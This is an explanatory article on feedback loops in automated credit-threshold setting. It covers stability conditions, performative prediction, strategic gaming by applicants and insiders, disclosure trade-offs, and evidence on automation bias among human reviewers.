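next distance = current distance − *q* × (distance 12 rounds ago), with *q* = 0.64*k*

Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied equations of this form for population biology. As Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, states the condition, with *m* here for the number of rounds of delay, the distance dies away if and only if

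0 < *q* < 2 cos(*m*π / (2*m* + 1))

With no delay, the right-hand side is 2, which again gives a gain limit of 3.1. With *m* = 12, the right-hand side is 0.126, and the gain limit falls to about 0.20.

| Rounds before outcomes arrive | Largest safe gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.10 |

These limits assume that each model trains only on the newest loans with known outcomes. They also apply only to small disturbances near the resting point, so a large shock could still push the cut-off to one end of its range.

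With a delay, a fast rule is dangerous because it keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. Suppose the lender starts at *c* = 1 with a gain of 1, which settled smoothly when there was no delay. The model gives *I* = 0.50, and the cut-off falls by 0.20. Next month's model is still trained on loans made when everyone was approved, so it gives 0.50 again and the cut-off falls by another 0.20. The cut-off reaches zero after five months, long before any loan made under the tighter limits could show a result. Even with a safe gain of 0.1, the cut-off overshoots, falling to about 0.57 in the thirty-first month before rising back towards 0.655.

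Adjusting more often does not help the lender learn faster. If the lender waited 13 months between changes, each new model could train on loans made under the current cut-off. The equation would then have no delay term, and the lender could safely use a gain of up to 3.1 for each adjustment.

### When retraining alone converges

Most of the mathematics on such loops concerns a simpler arrangement, in which a company retrains a predictor on data that the previous predictor influenced. The central result is due to Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

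ε × *L* / γ < 1

Each symbol measures a different part of the loop.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
- *L* is the *smoothness* of the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. It caps how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or the data change.
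- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss. It is the least curvature the loss has anywhere, so a large γ means that training has a sharply defined best answer.

(Perdomo and colleagues write β for smoothness, but β has another meaning in the later work by Hardt.)

The condition works much like the gain limit. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most ε*L* and the next model by at most ε*L*/γ. If ε*L*/γ is below 1, each retraining brings any two possible histories closer together, so they all converge to the same model.

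Retraining can fail if any of the three requirements is missing, but in some cases the condition is stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a credit scorer on records of 18,357 people, some of whose features shifted in response to the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the response was weak and failed when it was strong. A variant that takes only one small step towards the new best model each round also converged for weak responses, although none of the values they tried met the theorem's requirement for that variant.

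*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) covers the case where some data respond to the model and the rest change for unrelated reasons. If at least half the data always come from outside the loop, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. But the stable point moves as outside conditions change, and retraining can only follow it, which works when the drift is mild but works badly when it is rapid. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that when several competing predictors of the same outcome update too aggressively, a stable system can become unstable and eventually chaotic.

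### Stable does not mean best

A *stable point* is a model that stays the same when retrained on the data its use produces. An *optimal point* is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce. A model can be one without being the other.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable and an optimal model with a biased coin. Each case belongs to one of two equally common groups, *X* = 1 or *X* = −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θ*X*. The true chance is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, so a more extreme prediction makes the outcome it favours more likely. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

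With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for the first group, which matches the actual rate. The optimal model predicts 83% when the actual rate is 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes towards certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Lenders should be wary of this kind of optimum because, if high predicted risk raises interest rates and high rates cause defaults, a model could improve its accuracy by making borrowers' outcomes more certain.

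When feedback is weak, the stable and optimal points lie close together. Perdomo and colleagues bound the gap by 2ε/γ times the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. Stable points are also much easier to recognise. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, checking for stability only requires retraining the model and seeing whether it changes, whereas proving a model optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the data its own use would produce. The loss in both definitions is usually prediction error and need not be the lender's financial loss.

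### What a hard threshold does to the theory

The convergence theorem applies only when the data respond smoothly to changes in the model, and thresholds often prevent that. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model makes one prediction, θ, between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. For instance, a high prediction could be a warning that triggers help which always works. Retraining on an outcome of 0 gives a prediction of 0, which triggers no help, so the outcome is 1 and the next prediction is 1. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 for ever, each with the largest possible error. A fixed prediction of ½ would have a squared error of 0.25, but retraining never settles there.

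The step version of the lender's rule, which switches between 0.70 and 0.80, can also swing. Suppose the coefficient on debt is 30% larger than the one on card utilisation. At a cut-off of 0.80, debt ranks first, so the rule tightens to 0.70. The narrower range then drops debt to second place, and the rule loosens to 0.80 again. The lender would accept applicants between the two values in some months and refuse them in others. The rule has no gain that could be lowered to stop the swing.

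*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real case of a sudden response. Wisconsin's public schools give extra help to students whose predicted values fall below a cutoff, and the likelihood of graduation jumps at that cutoff. Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to train each new model on the whole history instead of the latest round, then pick one of the resulting models at random for each case. They proved that this mixture becomes stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would have done better on average over the data the mixture produced. In the alternating example, training on the whole history brings the predictions close to ½.

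The random choice may be necessary, since a single stable model sometimes doesn't exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable when feedback is strong. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) calls the older assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". Their method reduces the required number of deployments to roughly the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. That suits their example of a social media platform that can deploy a few dozen models a year, but a lender that waits a year for each model's outcomes would need decades to try as many.

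### Hardt's stable signals

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to when the model's influence is large. Hardt divides the average outcome for a case into two parts. One is a *stable signal*, α*f*\*, which doesn't depend on the model. The other is β times the current prediction *f*, so β is the strength of the feedback. With squared error as the loss, each retraining gives

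next *f* = (α*f*\* + β*f*) / (1 + δ)

The number δ is a penalty that the engineer may add to discourage large predictions. With no penalty, δ is 0.

Suppose a lender predicts its loss on each loan and charges more interest where it expects to lose more. The higher interest pushes some borrowers into default. For one borrower, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the interest rate is $10, and the lender currently predicts a total loss of $30.

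With β = 0.5 and no penalty, the next three predictions are $25, $22.50 and $21.25, and they eventually settle at $20, half of which comes from the borrower and half from the prediction. With β = 1.2, the predictions are $46, $65.20 and $88.24, and they grow without limit because each predicted dollar of loss causes more than a dollar of actual loss. With β still at 1.2, adding a penalty of δ = 0.5 changes the predictions to $30.67, $31.20 and $31.63, and they settle at $33.33.

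In general, the predictions converge only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and they converge to

α*f*\* / (1 + δ − β)

So a large enough penalty can make the loop settle at any strength of feedback. In Hardt's example, display rank determines 90% of a website's clicks and an item's quality 10%, yet retraining eventually settles on quality. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so halving it takes about seven rounds.

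Once the loop settles, the predictions rank borrowers correctly but understate their losses. The first borrower's prediction settles at $33.33, but the actual loss averages $50 because the penalty shrinks every prediction. The prediction for a second borrower with a stable part of $20 would settle at $66.67, correctly twice the first borrower's figure. A lender that approved the safest 80% of applicants would therefore choose the right people. The correct ranking is little help to a lender with a fixed approval threshold, since declining everyone with a predicted loss above $40 would mean approving the first borrower by mistake.

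Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. For a single case the formula is

β = (1 + δ) × (third prediction − second) / (second − first)

The predictions $30, $25 and $22.50 change by −$5 and then −$2.50, so β is −2.50/−5, or 0.5. For a whole population, the formula combines the changes across all cases. Once the lender knows β, it can calculate the stable signal and the stable point without more retraining. The method works even when the predictions are running away.

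The formula works only if everything else stays constant. Suppose the stable part rises from $10 to $15 just before the second retraining. The third prediction is then $27.50, and the formula gives −0.5 instead of 0.5. Hardt acknowledges that three models are not enough to isolate the feedback when the environment also drifts, unless one knows something about the drift.

### A stable model with an unstable threshold

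These theorems cover retrained predictors, but the lender also has a separate rule that moves the cut-off according to importances. With enough data, retraining the lender's linear model gives the same coefficients whether the cut-off is 1 or 0.2. The model is therefore stable from the first round by Perdomo and colleagues' definition, yet at a gain of 4 the cut-off swings between 1 and 0.2 for ever. A company could correctly report that its model had converged and still treat applicants differently from one month to the next.

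Hardt's theorem also does not cover a hard cut-off. It allows a policy to change how often each kind of case appears, but it requires every kind to keep appearing, and a hard cut-off prevents that.

The general approach still applies if one treats the model, the importances and the cut-off as a single system and asks whether each full round shrinks a disturbance, as the gain calculation did. Hardt's three-point estimate also works roughly on the cut-offs themselves. At a gain of 1, three successive cut-offs were 0.800, 0.710 and 0.675. The second change was 0.39 times the first, close to the ratio of 0.36 that holds near the resting point. A lender could use this ratio to spot trouble, since a value below −1 would mean that the swings were growing. With real data, though, noise in the importances would make the ratio less precise.

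### Errors that pass from round to round

Noise is harder to handle in a loop because an error in one model changes the data for the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how the uncertainty builds up. For a model with one parameter, their result is

next variance = *g*² × current variance + new sampling variance

where *g* is how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit. Ordinary statistical methods treat each round as a fresh start and leave out the first term.

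They tested this on a simulated loan market in which higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers. With strong feedback (*g* of about 0.57) and 10,000 new loans per round, the standard 95% confidence interval contained its target parameter only 88.8% of the time by round 20, compared with 94.7% for their corrected interval. When a lender fitted its model once and ignored the feedback, its interval contained the stable point in only 4.4% of trials. With weak feedback the correction made almost no difference, so its usefulness depends on *g*, which a company rarely knows in advance. Gao and colleagues estimate *g* by deploying slightly altered versions of the policy and comparing the resulting data.

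They give a credit-score cut-off as an example of a quantity for which a policymaker needs such intervals. But their proofs require the probability of every possible case to change smoothly with the policy and never reach zero. A cut-off that excludes everyone above it breaks that requirement, so the method does not apply directly to the lender's rule.

The variance formula still applies approximately, with *g* equal to 1 − 0.64*k*. Suppose *I* varies by 0.04 from chance alone, as in the earlier example, and outcomes arrive without delay. At a gain of 1, the cut-off wobbles around 0.655 by about 0.043, enough to change the decision for roughly four applicants in every hundred. At a gain of 3, which is still below the stability limit, old errors fade so slowly that the formula gives a wobble of about 0.3. A gain of 0.1 reduces the wobble to about 0.01, but the cut-off then takes about ten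 rounds to cover half the distance to its resting point.

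## How can applicants and insiders game the loop?

So far, the invented lender's applicants have not reacted to its rules. Real applicants would, because a debt limit gives anyone just above it a reason to look less indebted. People inside the company may also want the limit to change, and when it is set from feature importances, they can change it without editing it directly.

### Faking a feature and improving it

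*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that gets people decisions they don't merit. This definition excludes using knowledge of a rule to become better qualified or to avoid an unjustified refusal.

Suppose applicants can hide debts from the lender for a few weeks but can't fake card utilisation, because the lender now takes it from two years of card companies' records. An applicant with *x* = 0.70 has, on average, a 21.2% chance of default. This applicant can lower the reported figure to 0.625 by hiding debt or by repaying it, and the lender sees the same number either way. Hiding the debt leaves the risk at 21.2%. Repaying it lowers the risk to 20% if the debt itself was straining the applicant's finances, but leaves it at 21.2% if the debt was only a sign of unstable work, as in an earlier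 example.

People can also game a model by trying to look risky. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital patients who might exaggerate their symptoms because a high-risk label brings extra follow-up care.

### A rule that expects a response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant sees the rule and may change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes features only if the cheapest route to acceptance costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and because it commits first, its best rule is the one that does this most accurately after everybody has responded.

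In the lender's case, suppose a loan is worth $100 to each applicant and hiding debt costs $10 for every 0.01 of *x*. The lender publishes its most profitable limit, 0.625. An applicant at 0.70 pays $75 to get under the limit and gains $25. An applicant at 0.74 would have to pay $115, more than the loan is worth, and so hides nothing. Everyone between 0.625 and 0.725 hides some debt, and the lender's profit falls from $31.25 to $30.45 per applicant.

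The lender can recover that money by publishing a limit of 0.525. Applicants with true debts up to 0.625 will hide enough to pass, and those with more will find that too expensive. The lender ends up with exactly the borrowers it wanted. Hiding debts still costs an average of about $5 across all applicants, but now the people spending it are good customers.

This works less well if some applicants never hide debts. If half never do, the lender's best limit is 0.575. The lender then refuses an honest applicant at 0.60, whose loan would have been profitable, and accepts a dishonest one at 0.65, whose loan loses money on average.

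With many features, finding the best rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where the cost of changing features depends on the difference between a value assigned to the new features and one assigned to the old. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that is only locally best is also hard, under a similar assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. These results describe worst cases. A lender with one limit can do the calculation on paper, but will find it harder to learn what faking costs.

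### The gaming cycle

A rule based on feature importances doesn't account for how much effort or money it takes to fake a feature. Faking affects the rule only by changing the feature's importance in the next model, which may rise or fall.

The lender whose rule has a target of 0.30 and a gain of 1 settled at a limit of about 0.655 when nobody cheated. If hiding debt costs $10 per 0.01, applicants hide only as much as they need to, so their reported debts cluster just below the limit, while the true debts of approved borrowers run up to 0.755. Borrowers at the limit then default unusually often, which raises *I* from 0.30 to 0.36 when the tree model is retrained. In response, the rule lowers the limit, which eventually settles at about 0.56.

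By then the lender is accepting almost the same range of true debts as before anyone cheated, but honest applicants are worse off. Someone at 0.60 who reports their debts truthfully used to get a loan and no longer does.

The opposite happens when faking has a flat price. Suppose a service charges a fixed fee to make any applicant's debts look like those of a typical approved borrower. Half of the applicants above the limit use it, but it has enough customers to stay open only while more than 30% of all applicants are above the limit. Reported debt then predicts risk less well among approved borrowers, so its importance falls and the rule loosens. This leaves too few applicants above the limit, and the service closes. Reported debt becomes informative again, and the rule tightens.

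| Round | Limit | Applicants above it | Service | *I* in the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.65 | 35% | Open | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 26% | Closed | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 31% | Open | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | Closed | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 31% | Open | 0.24 |

The limit keeps alternating between about 0.69 and 0.75, although the same gain settled smoothly when applicants were passive.

A simulation in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) shows a similar cycle. The model predicts an outcome from three behaviours, and the most predictive one is also the easiest to fake. The first model gives that behaviour a weight of 3.01. People fake it, so the second model gives it −0.02. They stop, and the third model goes back to 3.01. Each model fits its training data well but has an average squared error in the thousands when used. A rule designed to account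 for faking gives the behaviour a weight of 0.29 and has an error of about 7. The researchers chose parameters that make manipulation very damaging, and they note that retraining sometimes converges and that including data from earlier rounds can stabilize it.

### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues also tested their method on real people. Many Kenyan lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned what raises the score. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to a model's predictions instead.

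Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use. In the first stage, participants received randomly chosen weekly offers, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their responses showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The researchers estimated that offering one cent per item would produce about 29 extra outgoing texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls.

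In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some faced a standard rule fitted to ordinary phone use, and others a robust rule with weights based on predictions of how people would respond. For income, the robust rule put almost three quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the standard rule did, but only about an eighth less on outgoing calls.

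The researchers also randomly varied whether people saw the rule. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example of what participants saw: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could also try different amounts on a calculator.

The table gives the typical error across all the characteristics the app tried to guess. The error is the difference between what the app paid people and what the researchers would have paid them based on the true characteristic.

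| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate. A company that switched from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust rule would become only 9.3% less accurate. The robust rule itself was 11% less accurate when disclosed than when hidden. The $0.51 difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant, but the $0.19 difference for income alone is not.

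*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) put the losses at 23% and about 8%. The researchers' 2023 revision, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put them at 17% and 6%. The robust rule did better in every version, so the direction of the result looks more reliable than its exact size.

The experiment differs from a lending loop in several ways. Payments rose gradually with the prediction, so nobody faced a cut-off. Each challenge lasted a week, and the rules didn't change in response to feature importances. Phone use predicted the characteristics poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the experiment could measure gaming but not improvement.

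The average battery level of a person's phone shows why importance is a poor guide to which features deserve a strict limit. It was among the most predictive behaviours and was also easy to fake. A rule based on importance would rely on it heavily, at least until people noticed.

### Moving the importances themselves

Some people may want to move the limit rather than fake a feature to get past it. A group of borrowers could do this by coordinating their repayments, which become training data. If debt had no bearing on who defaulted in one loan out of twenty, *I* would fall from 0.30 to 0.28, and a gain of 1 would raise the limit by 0.02. That is a small effect for the work of taking out and managing so many loans. A system that learns from code changes or small payments would be much easier to influence, because people can submit those in bulk.

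Insiders can game the loop more easily than applicants can. A manager whose bonus depends on how much the company lends could add monthly debt payments to the model and present the change as a routine improvement. As an earlier example showed, adding that feature would loosen the limit. The manager could also train the model several times and keep the run with the lowest *I*, without faking a model or altering a record. If *I* varies by 0.04 between runs on the same data, the lowest of ten runs will typically be about 0.06 below the average, enough to raise the limit by 0.06 at a gain of 1.

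A developer can also build a model that misleads the software explaining it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) examines two explanation methods that probe a model with artificial cases, made by altering or mixing the values of real ones. Many of these cases look unlike any real person, so a model can learn to recognise them. The researchers built models that judged real people by race or sex but switched to a harmless feature when they detected an artificial case. The explanations often ranked the harmless feature first, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

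Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) showed in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* that more realistic artificial cases make the trick harder. But Laberge and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, made a sensitive feature look less important without changing the model. They carefully selected the background cases that SHAP compares people with, in a way that was difficult for an auditor's statistical tests to detect. If importances set a limit, this kind of deception changes who gets a loan as well as misleading people who read reports based on them.

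### Secrecy and disclosure

The Kenyan results suggest that keeping the rule secret helps for a while. When participants couldn't see the rule, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could. But the rule can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a press report of a fraudster who studied a phone lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Some laws also require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, which limits how much they can hide.

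Keeping the approval rule secret can even increase a company's mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) analyses applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the company makes up to 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with a public rule, where γ measures how slowly applicants forget old rules. With γ = 0.9, that is up to ten times as many. Because the result covers worst cases and assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly, it doesn't predict how many more mistakes an ordinary lender would make. But a limit that moves after every retraining still leaves applicants responding to old rules. Someone who pays down debt to reach last month's limit of 0.75 may find that it is now 0.69.

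Disclosure can also improve behaviour if people can do something useful with the information. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that hires using one feature that affects job performance and another that is only correlated with it. Once the firm reveals how it uses the second feature, all applicants work on it, and the firm can no longer use it to tell them apart. Applicants then have to compete on the feature that affects performance, which can leave the firm better off. They usually prefer secrecy in those cases because disclosure forces them to make more effort. In the lender's case, disclosing the limit does the most good if debt causes defaults and repaying debts is easier than hiding them.

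A company can also disclose only some information. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a method that gradually releases enough information about a rule for qualified people to pass, but not enough for unqualified people to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies can publish error rates, including how they differ between groups, without helping anyone game the system. They also warn that a company may cite gaming as an excuse to hide a bad model. That risk is greater when a company sets approval thresholds from feature importances, because secrecy would also hide any manipulation by insiders.

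Before it introduced RADAR, Meta used a risk score to block some code changes during sensitive periods such as holidays. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers were shown the score, the reasons for it and possible actions to lower it. Meta prioritized model features that developers could understand and act on.

Developers can easily alter some features, such as the size of a change and the number of files it touches, but can't easily alter others, such as whether a file caused an earlier incident. Suppose a change has a 3% chance of causing an incident and the limit is 2%. The developer splits it into three changes with a 1% chance each, and all three pass. If reviewers catch more faults in small changes, splitting makes the code safer. If they don't, the total risk is still about 3%, even though the incident rate per change has fallen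 by two thirds.

Abreu and colleagues tested the score on past changes and found that blocking the riskiest half would have stopped 84.6% of those that caused serious incidents. This test measured how well the model ranks changes, but not what developers did after seeing the display. Meta could measure that by showing the suggested actions to a random half of developers and comparing incidents per finished task. Counting by task would prevent developers from improving the result just by splitting a change into smaller ones.

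## What is lost when no person reviews each adjustment?

If nobody reviews a new threshold before it takes effect, an insider can loosen it more easily, and honest mistakes are more likely to get through. A reviewer might notice that a change came from noise or a broken data feed, that it hurts a group nobody is measuring, or that a year of small changes has added up to a policy nobody chose. But experiments suggest that reviewers often miss mistakes, so how much is lost depends on the kind of review the company gave up.

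### What a reviewer could catch

The lender's rule with a target of 0.30 and a gain of 1 settled at a cut-off of 0.655. Chance alone moves that cut-off by about 0.04, as calculated earlier. A reviewer who knew this would refuse a change of that size or ask for more training runs. Software can make the same check more consistently, so the need to catch noise is a weak reason to employ a reviewer.

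A broken data feed is a better reason for human review, because a person may notice that the data make no sense. Suppose a fault makes 20% of applicants appear to have no debts, and the lender approves them all. Once their outcomes reach the training data, reported debt predicts default poorly. With a linear model, *I* falls from 0.30 to about 0.05, and the rule raises the cut-off from 0.655 to 0.90. The fault first lets in risky borrowers by hiding their debts, then lets in more by loosening the limit for other applicants. Anyone who read a page of recent applications would wonder why a fifth of the applicants had no debts.

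A reviewer can also check how a change affects groups that the target doesn't measure separately. If young parents' debt ratios mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8, lowering the cut-off from 0.655 to 0.615 would refuse another 4% of all applicants but about another 13% of young parents. Neither *I* nor the overall default rate would show this difference. People at Hyundai noticed a similar problem when delinquency rose among customers with low credit scores while the overall rate fell.

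Small steps are harder to notice. If a rule loosens a limit by 1% every week, after a year the limit is 1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68 times its original value. The table shows the effect on the lender if its cut-off starts at 0.50.

| Week | Cut-off | Default rate on loans | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 14.0% | $30.00 |
| 13 | 0.57 | 14.6% | $31.00 |
| 26 | 0.65 | 15.2% | $31.21 |
| 39 | 0.74 | 15.9% | $30.25 |
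| 52 | 0.84 | 16.7% | $27.59 |

The first step admits one extra applicant in 200. Profit rises for about five months, because the original limit was too strict, and stays above its starting level until week 41. By the end of the year, the lender approves 84% of applicants instead of 50%. The approved applicants closest to the limit default 23% of the time, and the lender loses money on anyone whose chance of default is above 20%.

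A person who approved every adjustment might also have missed the cumulative change if the screen compared each new limit only with last week's. Steady tightening is even easier to miss, because the people it turns away never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. At 1% a week, it reduces a limit by 41% in a year.

### What review costs

If software adjusts 200 rules daily and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each change, the reviews take about 12,000 hours a year, or roughly seven full-time staff. Adjusting the rules weekly would cut this to about one. Rushing the reviews is a poor way to save time. *What You Can Do to Overcome Discrimination by AI*, an article by the Dutch bank Rabobank, warns that someone who handles thousands of AI-supported decisions a day will not catch every subtle pattern.

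Delay also costs money. Srijan Nagar, co-founder of FinBox, writes that changing a credit rule takes four to six weeks in most organisations, but FinBox sells software for changing rules faster, and he gives no data to support the claim. In the recession described earlier, keeping the old cut-off of 0.80 left the lender $14.45 worse off per applicant. With 1,000 applicants a week, a five-week delay would cost it about $72,000.

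However, Nagar blames the delay on waiting for engineers, not on the time risk managers take to decide. Nagar proposes letting risk managers change rules themselves and try them on a small group of borrowers first, which keeps a person in charge. Ten minutes of review also adds little to the year or more that a lender waits for loan outcomes. Speed matters more in fraud prevention, where criminals can change their methods within days.

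The evidence for automating decisions on individual loans is stronger. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment at a large car-loan company, in which automated decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses where people made the lending decisions until 2020, software made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have made them since then with the software's advice. The paper found that the officers added more profit when a decision depended on "soft" information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

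### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency by asking 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

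Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what to count. Someone reviewing thresholds would easily notice a cut-off of 7.5 instead of 0.75, but would also face many errors of the harder kind, such as a normal-looking cut-off that had loosened because a manager added a correlated feature.

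Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures. Their accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, a company that requires a written reason to block a change but only a click to approve it should expect people to block fewer changes. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who had earlier expressed more scepticism about AI were more accurate.

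Training may help people resist wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. But experts also follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, while good advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

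In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. But the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real jobs, and many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the result.

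Reviewers of threshold changes are also at a disadvantage because most of the changes they see will probably be harmless. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average.

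Adding reviewers doesn't fix this if the majority decides. If each of three people has a 48.9% chance of catching a problem, at least two of them will catch it only 48.4% of the time. Epping and colleagues had more success by changing the mix of test cases with known answers that workers saw. In their field experiment, 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous, and workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test cases were cancerous instead of a fifth. A company could try the same approach by mixing known bad adjustments into its reviewers' work.

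Repetition may make matters worse. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) considers people who agree with an algorithm more often the longer they use it. For them, a trial that randomly shows or withholds the algorithm's advice in each case will misjudge the effect of that advice, and the error grows as the trial gets longer. So even a long trial may not show how the advice affects a reviewer who has approved changes every day for years.

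Reviewers can also do harm by overruling good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the rest did better, apparently by using relevant information it lacked, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem.

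A reviewer can be sceptical of software and still fail to correct its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. They were told whether the AI advising them ignored gender and nationality or used both. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and its advice made them less likely to choose women and Italians. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness, so a bank's reviewer might well approve a profitable change that treats some customers unfairly.

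Review worked much better when a real data feed broke. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined 11,802 reports. Among those with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These were good choices, since over half of the investigations into underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

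The staff could still read the original records, and they had experience making decisions without a score. But they were correcting individual cases and didn't see the inputs to the score, which might have revealed the fault. The lender needs someone to catch both errors in individual cases and faults in the inputs. A loan officer who spots an applicant's missing debts can refuse that loan, but if nobody repairs the feed, the zeros recorded for other applicants' missing debts will still loosen the limit.

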